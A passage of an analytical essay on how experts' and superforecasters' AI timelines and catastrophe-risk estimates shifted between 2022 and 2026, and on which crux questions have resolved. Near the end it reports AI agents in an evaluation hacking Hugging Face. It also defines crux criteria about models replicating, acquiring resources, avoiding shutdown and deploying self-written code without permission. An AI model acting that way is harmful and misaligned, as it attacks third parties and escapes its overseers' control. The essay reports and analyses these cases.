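| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. They were also less worried about AI risk, which is weak evidence that disagreement over the risk follows beliefs about capability growth.

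Most groups of forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

However, the institute found that the correlations between individual tournament forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero.

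We can't learn much about growth from this result, because the accuracy score covered all the resolved questions, not only those about AI. Participants expected too much from green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Someone who expects all technologies to advance quickly would have done well on the AI questions and badly on the hydrogen one. A score based only on the AI questions would show whether the people who foresaw AI progress were also the most worried, though it would be noisy because there were so few questions.

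It also isn't known whether these surprises changed anyone's mind about extinction. Participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, and there seems to be no published second round. More of the AI questions they answered will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### The same panel, nine months later

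The institute's newer project is a panel that answers questions every month for three years. Its aim, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), is to map what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public expect from AI. Superforecasters also take part.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. Experts and superforecasters answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

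This is the best available evidence that fast progress changed the same people's expectations over time, and superforecasters' expectations changed most. But about 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

In 2022, the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, but on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. Both groups give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters also expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*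 reports that in late 2025 the two groups made similar forecasts about AI's contribution to AI research.

If the growth explanation is right, the gap between the two groups' risk estimates should have shrunk along with the gap in their timelines. Comparing their catastrophe forecasts from 2022 and 2026 would help test this, although the institute recruited the two sets of experts differently.

People can expect more from AI without being more pessimistic about it. The superforecasters had moved furthest towards expecting a powerful AI, yet about 70% of them thought AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive, compared with 58% of the experts. Someone can hold that view and still see a higher chance of disaster than before.

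### Risk under slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI, with the same threshold as in the tournament, more than 10% of people dying within five years. Respondents answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

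| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts see about five times as much risk this century if AI advances rapidly by 2030. This supports the growth explanation more than most of the 2023 conditional forecasts do, perhaps because the rapid scenario involves much more change than any single crux. In that scenario, AI can already do nearly everything, which includes several developments that the collaboration asked about one at a time.

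The increase is smaller in percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, with no scenario specified, the experts' median estimate was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. An expert with these median views who became certain of rapid progress would raise their estimate for 2050 from 2% to 5%. A smaller surprise that moved 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one would add 0.2 × (5% − 1%), or 0.8 percentage points.

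The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and their median date for AGI was 2033. They expect AI much earlier than the panel's experts and see much more risk. But even when the experts assume rapid progress, their median is 10%, less than half the safety leaders' figure. The comparison is only rough because the outcomes differ. People could lose power without dying, and a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity without ending it. Still, the comparison suggests that much of this gap would remain even if both groups expected AI to arrive early.

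Respondents to another survey, by AI Digest, also had both fairly short timelines and high estimates of catastrophic risk, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which describes them as junior. About half the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research, so the survey probably appealed to people who already took the idea of self-improving AI seriously.

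The panel's 2026 figures also cannot show that experts have become more worried since 2022. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, which is higher than the panel's experts gave even for the rapid scenario. This difference is more likely to come from who was surveyed than from experts becoming less worried after four years of surprising progress. The tournament had only about 30 AI experts, many of them connected to effective altruism, while the panel covers a broader range of professions.

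In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as many as 10% of people, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. That disagreement is about how people would respond, so it remains even when both sides assume the same speed.

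A full substitution test would also need each person's probability for the two scenarios, but the institute's first survey asked for something slightly different, the share of the panel that would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Someone who is 60% sure of slow progress might expect 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens, so the two numbers can differ a lot. After readers pointed this out, the institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

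### The mathematics crux has happened

The participants in the 2023 collaboration made forecasts about events by 2030, and at least one of those events has already occurred. The question tagged "AI solving novel math problems" asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. AI counts as responsible if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judges that people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. The concerned group put the chance at 10% and the skeptics put it at 20%.

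On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) describes the result and a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute could matter to a strict panel if the method was key to the solution and came from a person. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November, and that problem is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. The panel has not ruled publicly, but a "no" seems very unlikely.

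The event surprised almost everyone. As recently as 2025, the median expert on the institute's panel gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040.

The 2023 participants' own forecasts, though, imply that they should hardly change their risk estimates. The skeptics' median was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median was 20% if it did and 23.75% if it didn't, but this difference may only reflect that the two medians came from different people. The question's value of information was zero for the median skeptic.

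If those forecasts were right, this is a clear case of AI greatly exceeding expectations without affecting the disagreement about extinction. It is unknown whether they were right, because nobody seems to have asked the participants again, and the panel's survey on catastrophic risk closed three months before OpenAI's announcement.

The real change could be larger for two reasons. The participants were imagining a solution at any time up to 2030, and a solution in 2026 would be stronger evidence of fast progress than one in 2029. People also don't always predict their own reactions well, as the concerned participants' unexpected response to policy news in 2023 showed.

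### The other 2030 cruxes

The question "AI Forecasting skill" looks likely to turn out the same way. It asks whether an AI in 2030 will be more accurate than the median forecast of ten superforecasters on 100 questions, half of which have long records to work from. The concerned group gave this a 33% chance and the skeptics 19%. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. By November, AI forecasters equalled or beat top human performance on traditional questions, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

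Meeting the crux is harder than matching one person, because a group's median forecast is usually more accurate than its members' forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. But AI has more than three years left to meet the crux. If it does, the skeptics' median risk estimate would double to 0.20%, and the concerned group's would be 26% instead of 21%.

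Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do. Human forecasters haven't proved it either, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether anyone's conditional forecasts are accurate. Most of the evidence about what would change people's minds on AI risk consists of such forecasts.

The cruxes about dangerous behaviour are closer to what the two groups disagree about, and here the exact wording matters:

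- METR finding. Models must show that they can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in real conditions or a close simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. That is alarming, but it isn't a finding that models have all three abilities.
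- Disabling an AI after it seeks power. The list of qualifying behaviour includes hacking on its own initiative, which the same incident seems to satisfy. The developer must also try to disable or destroy the system because of it, and the system must have cost at least $10 million. Stopping an evaluation or delaying a release would probably not be enough.
- AI writes AI. Leading AI companies now use AI to write most of their code, but there is no known case of an AI improving AI-writing software unasked and deploying it without permission.
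- Required testing. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI before deployment, and the skeptics 10%. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate advanced AI but had passed none of them, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. In June the government did suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but that order restricted access to models already released and didn't require tests.

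The concerned group's most informative question is whether three of five named alignment researchers will halve their risk estimates. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano, one of the five, now thinks there is a real danger that people will very soon lose control of AI in a way that is "catastrophic and irreversible". His estimate doesn't seem to have halved, though three of the other four could still halve theirs.

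Christiano's concern also seems to have grown as AI advanced. In 2019 he described failures that could take years to unfold, so his worry didn't depend on an intelligence explosion then. He now seems to expect less time. But his fear is about losing control, and a single statement isn't enough to tell how much of the change comes from the pace of progress and how much from how AI systems have behaved.

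Answering the skeptics' most informative question, whether the tournament's median superforecaster will put the extinction risk at 5% or more, will require a new survey in 2030. Until then, AI models may provide the most regular record of changing risk estimates. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several models forecast catastrophic risks every week. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The forecasts from before and after the next surprise should be comparable if the institute can separate the effect of the news from the effect of replacing old models with new ones.
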